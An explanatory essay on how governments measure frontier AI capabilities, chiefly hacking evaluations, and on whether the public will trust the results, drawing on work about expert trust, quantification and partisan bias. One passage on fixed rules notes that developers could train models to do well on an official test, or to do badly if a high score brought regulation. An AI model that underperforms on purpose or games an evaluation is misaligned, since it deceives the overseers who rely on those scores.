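# Government measurement of frontier AI capabilities and public trust in the results

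## What official AI measurement is and what it would mean to trust it

Several governments now pay public bodies to test what the most capable AI systems can do, and some of these bodies publish part of what they find. The United Kingdom set one up in November 2023, the United States has one inside its Department of Commerce, and the European Union has an office with legal powers to run such tests. Legislators, companies and voters have to decide whether to license AI, prepare for it or leave it alone, but they disagree about how capable the systems are, which they need to know first.

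People disagree widely about what AI can do. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, described two camps in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Some people think today's systems are pattern-matchers, badly suited to the conceptual leaps needed to build better AI. Others think they already hold enough human ideas to design and test their own successors. Darren Jones, a former British minister whose letter appears in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, described opinion in September 2026 as ranging from the end of humanity to "marketing hype".

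Few people can measure an AI system's capabilities themselves. An afternoon with a chatbot shows little about whether it could find a flaw in a bank's software. Finding that out takes specialists, computing power and, for an unreleased model, the developer's permission. Developers can do it, but they have conflicting interests in the answer, since impressive results attract investors and alarming ones attract regulators. British ministers noted in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of advanced systems took place inside the top companies, where no outsider could verify the results. Three years later, AI companies were still the main source of facts about the technology and its risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and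 Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting by the leading developers on how much of their own research is now done by AI.

### One test and its score

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. For example, a model may be able to write a working program for breaking into computers but refuse whenever a customer asks for one.

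The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs such tests on hacking. It sorts computer-security tasks into four levels, from novice to expert, with the apprentice level corresponding to a person with less than a year's experience. Its automatically marked tests include "capture the flag" exercises, in which the system must exploit a planted weakness in a computer to get a hidden piece of text. A program can mark these exercises by checking whether the system produced the text. Testers normally run each task ten times for each model, and the score is the share of successes. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks was 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

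A score like this becomes part of an official record when a public body publishes it under its own name, with the method behind it and any later corrections. A number in a minister's speech does not qualify, because nobody can trace how it was produced or learn of later changes. The standard example of such a record is official statistics, the figures on the economy and society, such as the unemployment rate, that public bodies produce under professional rules. So far, government AI measurement only loosely resembles these statistics. UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation. Its trends report combines results from many models and is not intended to rank particular models or developers, and it leaves out the details of the most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

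### The bodies that measure

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, by its own account, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It was called the AI Safety Institute until ministers renamed it in February 2025 (Silicon Republic, *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*, 2025). It tests leading models before and after their release, but it can test them before release only if developers agree. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes these agreements as voluntary. Under its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe" and takes no part in decisions to release one. It publishes a trends report, which the department promised would appear regularly in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute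 gives clearest picture yet*.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" added to the name. This report uses CAISI, the name on most of its published work. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the 2025 change left its main role mostly unchanged. It drafts guidance and voluntary standards and evaluates models, and it too depends on agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government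 now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also lend it versions with weaker safeguards, so testers can measure abilities on tasks the public version would refuse.

NIST's list of CAISI's work includes only a few of those evaluations, among them joint tests with UK AISI and studies of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has since stopped publishing reports, lost its permanent head and begun to answer informally to a White House office. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

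The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can use the EU's AI Act to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and impose fines. However, the Act does not require the Commission to publish the scores, and it requires officials to protect confidential information, so the office may add little to the public record despite having the strongest legal right to examine models.

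These bodies meet in an international network, which first gathered in San Francisco in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network has no power over developers, but it can offer common methods, and it has published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement.

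Two nonprofits produce much of the AI measurement that people quote. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, California, tests how far AI systems can work on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. It takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges using a significant amount of free access to their models. It also has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office. Epoch AI collects data on AI and maintains an index that combines scores from many tests. It is funded by donations, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, more than twice CAISI's annual funding.

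The British founding paper gives one reason to have an official record even though private groups already keep a good one: tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold. Another reason is public accountability. A parliament can question a public body about its methods and change its mandate, whereas a nonprofit answers to its board and its donors. That is an argument about what an official body could be, and until such a body publishes steadily, people will use the private figures.

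### The figure, its interpretation and the policy

A record has authority, as the term is used here, when opposing parties use the same figure, even when it hurts their case, and argue about what follows from it. In most years, governments and opposition parties quote the same unemployment rate while arguing about who caused it and what to do.

Suppose two members of a parliament are debating AI. Reed wants strict rules for developers and Marsh wants none. Reed says that models went from completing a tenth of apprentice-level hacking tasks to completing half in under two years, that amateurs will soon be breaking into hospitals, and that no developer should release a model without a licence. Marsh could reject the figure of half because the institute that chose the tasks depends on fear of AI for its funding. He could accept the figure but reply that exploiting a planted weakness on a test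 computer is very different from breaking into a hospital network that staff are watching. Or he could agree that amateurs will become more dangerous and still oppose licences, because hospitals need the same models to find their own weak spots.

Marsh has rejected the figure, its interpretation and the policy. Only the first, his disbelief in the figure of one half, is a failure of the measuring body's authority. Whether the exercise resembles a hospital is a question for experts, and whether to license developers is a question for a parliament. No measuring body should hope to settle either question by publishing a score.

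The debate so far has tested only Marsh's trust in the record, because the figure suits Reed. If the next year's score stays at half, Marsh will gladly quote it as proof that the danger has levelled off. If Reed discovers only then that the institute chose its tasks badly, she never accepted the record as an authority and merely liked what was in it.

Real figures can combine a count, such as "half", with a judgement, such as "apprentice-level", which describes how much experience a person would need for the same tasks. Marsh could reasonably accept the count and reject the label. UK AISI also cautions that its evaluations do not capture everything that determines real-world impact, so Reed is relying on her own judgement when she applies the score to the hospital.

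A case from November 2026 shows all three kinds of dispute, though over a private figure. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the calculation from test scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the result as a sign that time was running out and wrote that society could stop the developers. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, argues that the same result is no reason to panic and warns against policies that would stigmatise the use of AI to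 improve AI. Because both writers accept the figure, they can argue about how to respond to it. Some other readers doubted the figure because Anthropic had removed so much of the evidence. Others attributed the company's progress to spending on computing power, an explanation METR had considered and rejected for the acceleration.

Official bodies can make the three harder to separate. The ministry stressed in December 2025 that UK AISI's trends report was not meant to recommend policy. In November 2026 UK AISI sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a letter giving its judgement that AI capabilities could, on the current course, outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained highly uncertain. Burnham read this to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported, and used it to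 argue for an international agreement. He also asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. None of this is improper, and advising the government is part of UK AISI's job. But opponents of Burnham's agreement now have a motive to doubt the institute too, and their doubt may extend from the letter to the test scores.

### Trust and trustworthiness

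A figure's authority depends on what people do with it. A politician who privately doubts the unemployment rate may still quote it, because quoting a rival number would invite ridicule. That only works while enough other people trust the statisticians, so a record needs some trust to have authority, but this leaves open what kind of trust it needs.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude towards a person or institution, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or institution, which O'Neill takes to consist of competence, honesty and reliability. Either can exist without the other. In a 2013 talk she cited the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff as an example of too much trust. She also said that sensible trust is specific. For example, someone may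 trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. By the same reasoning, a citizen can trust UK AISI to count successes on a hacking test but withhold judgement on its forecasts about human control of AI.

O'Neill argues that people should trust what is trustworthy and distrust what is not, so calls for "more trust" are misguided. Trust in a measuring body should therefore depend on how good its measurements are. UK AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do. Readers who trusted it completely would take its score for that limit and write laws to fit, while readers who didn't trust it at all would discard the results of careful testing because they dislike the government that paid for it.

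Public trust can also rise without the institute becoming more trustworthy. Ministers can praise their institute or rename it. The institute can keep the support of every party by publishing only uncontroversial findings that are useless to all of them. A survey showing that public trust had risen would not show which of these had happened.

Trust can also fall for good reasons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's concession that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Someone who read this and became less sure of the doubled rate was placing trust as O'Neill recommends. METR's candour lowered confidence in the figure but was a reason to think better of METR. Most people will never rerun a test or see the redacted pages, so they have to judge a measurer by conduct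 they can observe, such as admitting the limits of its evidence or publishing a result that embarrasses the minister who funds the work.

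## How people judge technical claims they cannot check

Suppose a parliamentary committee hears two witnesses on UK AISI's hacking score. A scientist from the institute says the tasks are a fair test of apprentice-level skill, and a security consultant says they are far too easy. The members have to decide whom to believe, although they could not tell a hard task from an easy one even if the institute showed them both.

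In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether laypeople can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another without first becoming experts themselves. He was answering another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman agreed that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argued that the novice may still have reasons to think one expert's grounds are better than another's. He listed five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

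### Reasons for trusting an expert

A novice can learn a little from the experts' arguments. The committee will not understand most of what the scientist and the consultant say, but its members can notice whether each witness answers the other. If the consultant rebuts every point and the scientist rebuts none, that is some evidence that the consultant knows more. Goldman warned that this evidence is weak, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

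Agreement among experts can be worth less than a headcount suggests. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Let H be the claim that a model can complete half the tasks, X a first institute's report that H is true, and Y a second institute's report of the same thing. Together the reports favour H by this ratio:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

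The first fraction is the weight of the first report. If the first institute would report H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the fraction is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The second fraction is what the second report adds. If the second institute repeats the first one's findings 90% of the time, whether they are true or false, the fraction is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and its agreement adds nothing. If it runs its own tests, it might confirm 90% of true findings but only 30% of false ones. The fraction is then 0.9/0.3, or 3, so its agreement triples the weight of the evidence to 12. The second institute's agreement adds weight as long as it is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong, even if it isn't wholly independent.

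An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a comparison works only when some experts don't share the interest. If a whole field exaggerates its findings to attract funding, consulting more of its members will not help.

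Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence of all. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see the answer. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must have knowledge that others lack, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy. But novices seldom have the record to hand. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

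Elizabeth Anderson, a political philosopher, took up the same problem on behalf of voters. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asked how a democracy can base policy on science that most citizens cannot follow. Her answer was that citizens can judge the scientists instead, on three counts:

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people from laypersons, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers whose work other experts use and the leaders of the field.
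- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest, faked or selectively chosen data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents all count against a witness.
- **Responsibility.** A responsible expert answers to other experts, which means sharing data and methods, submitting work for review and responding to criticism. Anderson's example of a failure is someone who says there are no fossils linking one species to another, hears a palaeontologist describe a series leading from four-legged animals to whales, and then repeats the original claim. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that no reply was given.

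Anderson advises that citizens then check whether the experts who pass these tests agree, using literature reviews, surveys of researchers and statements by scientific academies. Citizens are advised to suspend judgement until there is a consensus.

She tried the criteria on climate change, using only what a person with a high-school education could find near the top of a Google search. In 2010 that was enough to make the criteria easy to apply. Through Wikipedia she found a survey in which 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributed significantly to warming. But many people had not applied the criteria. A Gallup poll from the same year found that only half of Americans believed most scientists thought warming was happening.

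Climate science may also be an unusually easy case. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson replied that knowledgeable citizens ought to provide a clear account where none exists. One job of an official record would be to provide such an account of AI capabilities.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Neil Levy doubts that the criteria can do what Goldman and Anderson want from them. He accepts that people sensibly use them to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, but argues that they cannot help someone who starts out trusting the wrong people, or nobody. One criterion is agreement among experts, but climate contrarians often grant that most scientists disagree with them and attribute this to groupthink. To answer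 them, a layperson would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another's work. The right amount varies by field and takes expertise to judge. Citation counts have the same weakness, because a dissenter can blame a low count on gatekeeping.

If Levy is right, publishing more evidence of an institute's competence will mostly persuade people who already trust someone who vouches for the institute. An institute that wants to persuade two opposed parties would then need to have its work examined by people each party already trusts.

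### One hacking score, judged from outside

UK AISI's score of 50% on apprentice-level hacking tasks gives a layperson something to try the criteria on, and some of them work well.

A layperson can learn about the institute's interests from its own website, for instance. The institute needs government money, which might tempt it to make AI look alarming, as Marsh suspects. It also needs the developers' consent, which might tempt it to judge them leniently. But a layperson can't tell from the website which pressure is stronger or whether either has affected the score.

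Outsiders can also see some signs of honesty and responsibility. UK AISI describes how it marks its tests and says that it may be underestimating what models can do. If a critic publicly claimed that the models had seen the answers during training, anyone could see whether the institute addressed the claim. Its secrecy is harder to assess. Anderson counts it against experts if they withhold data "for no good reason", and the institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. Preventing misuse is a good reason, but secrecy would also hide a test's weaknesses, and outsiders cannot tell from the omission alone whether the test is weak.

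Agreement between sources helps readers judge a claim only once they have found out where each result came from. A joint test by CAISI and UK AISI counts as one finding, even though two institutes published it. A developer's own score adds more evidence if the developer ran different tasks than if it ran the same ones. News reports that repeat an institute's figure add none. A patient reader could establish who ran which tests, but would struggle to judge whether two sets of tasks share the same flaw.

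Credentials are a less useful guide to whom to trust on AI evaluation than on climate science, because Anderson's ranking relies on journal articles, citations and prizes, while much of the leading work on AI evaluation appears in reports by institutes and companies. People can tell from the size of UK AISI's technical staff that it is a serious organisation, but not whether it chose its hacking tasks well.

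Above all, the institute lacks a track record. It is still young, and the score is not a prediction that an ordinary person could later check. Even a wave of hospital break-ins would not confirm the score, because the attackers might have succeeded without AI, and a year with few break-ins might only mean that the developers' safeguards had worked. To build the kind of record Goldman had in mind, a measuring body would have to publish dated forecasts that outsiders can check, such as whether a specific kind of attack will succeed outside the laboratory by a certain year.

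People do use records of past accuracy when they have them, though imperfectly. McMahon and Rholes (2023), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, ran an experiment with monetary incentives in which participants saw how accurate a central bank's earlier forecasts had been. Past accuracy affected how much they relied on the bank, but less than economic theory predicts, and they gave too much weight to its most recent results. A body that has measured AI capabilities well for ten years should therefore expect one conspicuous mistake to reduce trust in it more than its full record warrants.

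Anderson's advice to suspend judgement until the experts agree is of limited use to the committee, whose members will have to act on an apprentice-level score they can only partly assess. If they wait for a consensus on what the score means, the law stays as it is, which is what Marsh wants.

### Fixed rules in place of judgement

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a history of quantification in science and public life, argues that officials who face suspicious outsiders have often responded by giving up discretion. Porter traces the prestige of numbers to this distrust, whereas the usual explanation is that they succeeded in physics and other fields then copied them. He argues that people adopt strict quantitative rules when others do not trust their judgement. Members of a small, close-knit group can rely on one another's skill and tacit knowledge, but strangers and rivals want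 a procedure that would give the same answer whoever carried it out.

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, illustrates this with American accountants. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's interpretation. Regulators wanted standard categories and largely got them. Porter sees the accountants' attachment to rules as a sign of weakness, because a stronger profession would have kept the right to say what the numbers meant.

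His other main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could build it. At first the Corps calculated loosely, and the congressmen overseeing it rarely objected, since they wanted projects for their own districts. But electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to hearings to question the Corps's sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. They seldom stopped a project, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion, and it had to spell out its methods.

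The worst conflict was between the Corps and another public agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on whether irrigation or flood control would bring the greater benefit, but the agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade. The episode helped persuade officials that all agencies needed a single method, applied by economists.

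AI testing still depends a good deal on judgement. Evaluators choose the tasks, decide which of them a person with under a year's experience could do, and set how much time and computing power a model gets. They also design the harness (the software and instructions around the model during a test), which can change the model's score. If Porter is right, evaluators will keep this freedom while their main readers are colleagues and friendly ministers, and lose it once their figures start to cost somebody money. If a licence ever depends on a hacking score, the developers' lawyers will challenge UK AISI's judgements as the railways challenged those of the Corps.

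The Kings River dispute suggests that fixed rules settle disputes only when the rival measurers share them. If CAISI and UK AISI tested the same model by different rules and published different scores, each side in a political argument could quote the score it preferred, even if both institutes had followed their own rules perfectly.

Rules also have drawbacks, which Porter illustrates with tax. Accountants look for loopholes in the tax code, the authorities write new rules to close them, and the accountants look for new loopholes. Developers who knew how an official test worked could likewise train their models to do well on it, or to do badly if a high score brought regulation. Company accounts can be legal and still misleading, and a strict rule would similarly stop evaluators from telling readers that a score had become misleading. A measuring body would do better to set fixed rules for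 scoring and publish its experts' interpretation separately, under their names.

Porter explains why institutions adopt rules, but his cases do not show that rules win over the public. At Kings River, the calculations themselves became another subject of dispute. Experiments are needed to test whether people believe official figures.

### Experiments on who supplies the figure

*Credible Sources and Sophisticated Voters* (Alt, Lassen and Marshall, 2016) reports a survey experiment in a large, nationally representative Danish panel, run after the financial crisis, when a centre-left coalition was in power. Voters first estimated current unemployment, and the researchers used the accuracy of each estimate to measure political sophistication. Voters then saw identical unemployment forecasts, attributed at random to the central bank, the government or the main opposition party.

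All groups revised their expectations when they received a forecast, and the less sophisticated voters did so substantially. The sophisticated voters also took account of what each source stood to gain. They responded more to good news from the central bank or the opposition than from the government, and more to bad news from the central bank or the government than from the opposition. The less sophisticated voters found the central bank more credible but did not distinguish between the government and the opposition.

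Among voters whose expectations the forecasts shifted, a fall of one percentage point in expected unemployment raised the probability of intending to vote for the government by 3.5 percentage points on average. The effect was 6 points among sophisticated voters, and the researchers found no effect among the rest. People's past votes made no difference to how they revised their expectations under the different treatments. This is encouraging for an official record, because supporters and opponents of the government learned from the same forecast in much the same way.

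UK AISI could gain credibility as the Danish opposition did, by publishing results that count against its own interests. If its budget depends on concern about AI, a report that AI models had stopped getting better at hacking would be especially believable. Developers cannot gain credibility this way as easily. A strong hacking score both helps and hurts them, so a listener cannot tell whether publishing it went against their interests.

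However, almost everyone agrees that unemployment is bad, and Alt and colleagues expected partisanship to matter less on an issue like this than on an ideological one such as immigration. A high AI score, by contrast, is good news to an investor but bad news to Reed.

People can judge technical claims much less well once an issue divides the parties, as climate change has. Anderson describes an experiment in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate science authors. Some participants read that an author considered global warming a high risk, and others read that the same author considered it a low risk. The researchers then compared egalitarians who favour collective action with individualists who favour hierarchy.

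| The author's view | Egalitarian communitarians who accept the author as an expert | Hierarchical individualists who accept the author as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Warming is a high risk | 89% | 23% |
| Warming is a low risk | 51% | 86% |

In each row, participants had the same evidence of expertise but judged its worth by the expert's conclusion. This is partisan motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether it suits one's side, though perhaps not only that. A sensible listener would think less of a qualified astronomer who announced that the Moon was hollow. People who are already sure about climate change may be reasoning in the same way, but from beliefs they formed for poor reasons. Either way, once voters have firm opinions about AI, they will judge the institute by whether its findings fit those opinions, however well qualified its staff are.

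Those opinions can take years to divide by party. Anderson reports that in 1998 just under half of both Republicans and Democrats believed global warming was happening. By 2008, 41% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats believed it. Both parties are more likely to trust a government record of AI capabilities if they get used to quoting it before they settle on opposite views of the technology.

### Numeracy and political bias

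One possible remedy is to teach people to read the evidence for themselves. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested an objection to this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), a study of 1,111 American adults. They gave participants a table of results and asked what it showed. Some participants saw results for a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks effective to anyone who compares 223 with 107, but only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, so users did worse.

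Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns on crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for some people, so that the correct answer supported gun control in one version and opposed it in the other. Participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and about 45 among those who were good with them. The researchers concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, working through the table when the easy answer was unwelcome and otherwise accepting it.

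That would be a problem for any body that hopes to persuade people by publishing its methods, since the readers best able to follow them would be the most biased. But other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Ballarini and Sloman did not find it in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), though Kahan and Peters responded that year with their own successful replication. Persson, Andersson and colleagues then ran a larger study with a plan registered in advance, *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021). They found that people misread tables to suit their politics, but did not find that numerate people did so more than others. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reached the same conclusion about numeracy with a large probability sample of Americans.

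The later studies deserve more weight, because detecting whether one group is more biased than another takes very many participants, and the original study had only 1,111, split among several versions of the table. People do seem to misread figures in favor of their politics, but it is doubtful that skill with numbers makes this worse. A measuring body therefore has no reason to withhold its methods for fear that skilled partisans will misuse them. It should also present its scores as rates and state how they compare, since most participants in the original study misread the table, including many who had no political reason to.

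### Sincere belief and loyal answers

All these studies depend on what people tell researchers, which may differ from what they believe. A Republican who tells a pollster that the economy shrank under a Democratic president may believe it, or he may not know and be using the question to criticise the president.

Two teams tried to separate these by paying people for correct answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), asked Americans factual questions on which the parties usually differ, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. In their first experiment, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. In a second, such payments reduced the gap by about 60%, or by about 80% when people could also earn a smaller sum for admitting they didn't know.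 Many people evidently had no firm belief and had been giving their party's answer instead.

Prior, Sood and Khanna found something similar in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), using two nationally representative surveys. They asked about economic conditions, offering some participants money for accurate answers and showing others only an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Both significantly reduced the partisan differences. The appeal's effect is more telling because it offered no reward. Without the appeal, some people had apparently treated a factual question as a request for their opinion.

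Political loyalty can affect people's answers even when they can see the evidence for themselves. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Schaffner and Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which contained more people. The Obama crowd was plainly larger, but about 15% of Trump voters chose the 2017 photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Those Trump voters probably recognised the pictures and took a side, rather than misjudging the crowds.

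In the payment studies, however, a smaller gap does not prove that the parties actually agree, because a participant who wants the money may give the answer she expects the researchers to mark as correct, whatever she believes. *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2021) also found that substantial gaps remained when participants were paid for correct answers. Partisans kept choosing sources friendly to their side even when a correct answer would earn them money, which is hard to explain as a show of party loyalty.

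Both readings are therefore partly right, and how much each applies probably depends on the subject. People are more likely to improvise an answer about last year's inflation than about a belief they have defended for years. AI scores are new and obscure, so most voters probably have no belief yet about what share of apprentice-level tasks a model can complete. If pressed for an answer, they would give one that fits their general feeling about AI.

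An official record has to address these two problems differently. If Marsh believes that models cannot hack, UK AISI has to change his mind, and the climate experiment suggests he will discount its experts because they disagree with him. If he knows they can, or has never thought about it, and says they cannot because his supporters enjoy hearing it, nobody has to change his mind. The record has enough authority if making the false statement puts him at a disadvantage, as it would if a budget office used only the official figure.

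Ordinary politics rarely penalizes people for being wrong, though. At a rally, as in an unpaid survey, the audience rewards loyalty and nobody checks the answers. People are more likely to defer to an official record when mistakes have serious consequences, as when an insurer prices the risk of a cyberattack or a ministry decides how many defenders to hire. A legislature that wants both parties to use UK AISI's figures could require such decisions to use them. Marsh might then keep his slogan for the rally but use the institute's score in committee, which would be enough for the record to serve its purpose. Even then, he could accept the figure and blame someone else for it, as the political scientist Martin Bisgaard found that partisans do with bad economic news.

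Most of this evidence concerns unemployment, guns and climate change, so applying it to AI testing is an inference. Research on trust in AI often addresses a different question. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI-ethics conferences and found that they often concentrated on technical attributes, such as robustness, at the expense of the social setting. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. It argues that independent certification would let buyers and regulators tell trustworthy AI products from imitations, as it does in healthcare and security. But the argument relies on the comparison with those industries, and the Danish experiment suggests that a certifier's credibility would depend on who it was and what it stood to gain. A direct test could copy the Danish design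 by giving people the same hacking score, attributed to UK AISI, a developer or a campaign group, and paying half of them for accurate answers about what the score showed.

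## Choosing the body: proposals for government evaluation agencies

In the Danish experiment, the better-informed voters judged a forecast partly by what its source stood to gain. A government that wants an official record of AI capabilities therefore has to decide early whose name to publish the results under, and any choice will lead some people to distrust them.

American states faced this problem in the nineteenth century, when legislators argued about wages and working hours with hardly any figures. Massachusetts founded a Bureau of Statistics of Labor in 1869, the first in the country, and put labour reformers in charge. Opponents soon accused the bureau of campaigning for workers, as Joseph Goldberg and William Moye recount in *The First Hundred Years of the Bureau of Labor Statistics* (1985). In 1873 the governor replaced its leaders with Carroll Wright, a lawyer and former state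 senator from outside the labour movement.

Wright's best-known count came during the depression of the 1870s, when newspapers and politicians kept repeating that three million Americans had no work, including at least 200,000 in Massachusetts. In 1878 Wright had local officials count the state's unemployed, and they found fewer than 30,000. He had told them to include only able-bodied men who really wanted work, which left out every woman who had lost her job. Critics could fairly attack that definition, but they knew what it was, whereas nobody could say where the three million figure came from.

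Congress created a federal labour bureau in 1884. The Knights of Labor, then the largest workers' organisation, wanted its own leader, Terence Powderly, to run it. President Chester Arthur instead chose Carroll Wright, who stayed for twenty years under presidents of both parties. Wright could not force employers to answer his questions, so he relied on their goodwill and promised not to identify them. His office grew into the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which now publishes the unemployment rate. Arthur could have appointed Powderly under the same law, but employers would have had much less reason to answer Powderly's questions.

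Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar case for AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI changes faster than governments can make rules for it, so governments should pay for staff and systems to continuously measure what AI systems can do and how their use affects society. A government could then spot a dangerous new ability or a harmful product sooner. They suggested starting with small pilot projects. Anthropic is now one of the companies such a body would test. The paper's case rests on what a government needs to know, and it leaves open why the government's opponents should believe the results.

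### Where the body could sit

A founder has six main options, which differ in who controls them and who is likely to object.

| Body | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Must developers cooperate? | Who has reason to distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry | A minister or senior official | The ministry | Usually not, though the EU can compel them | The opposition parties |
| Statistical agency | The head of government, often for a fixed term | The government, from a budget the legislature votes | Only if a law extends its surveys to AI | Whichever party the figures embarrass |
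| Office of the legislature | Legislative leaders | The legislature | Not without a subpoena or another agency's help | The executive, and the legislature's minority party |
| Security agency | The head of government or a minister | The government, often from a secret budget | If the law says so | Civil libertarians on the left and right |
| Licensed private verifiers | Each firm's owners or board | Usually the developers | Yes, if the law makes them hire one | People who want strict rules |
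| International panel | Member governments | Member governments and donors | No | Opponents of international regulation |

A ministry unit is the quickest body to set up, because a minister can often create one without a new law. UK AISI and CAISI both began this way. A later minister can redirect the unit just as quickly, unless its founder adds the protections against dismissal and pressure that official statisticians have.

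A statistical agency brings professional habits that AI testing still lacks, but it would have to give up its usual promise that nobody can identify a respondent in the published figures. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a useful score will often reveal whose model was tested. The agency could publish averages across many models, as UK AISI does in its trends report, but a legislator deciding whether to worry about a particular new model would learn little from an average.

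An evaluation office in the legislature is more independent of ministers, whose policies may look bad because of its figures. In the United States, though, the Constitution limits the powers of such an office. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official whom it can remove. An evaluation office led by such an official could report on models but could not fine a developer for refusing to hand one over.

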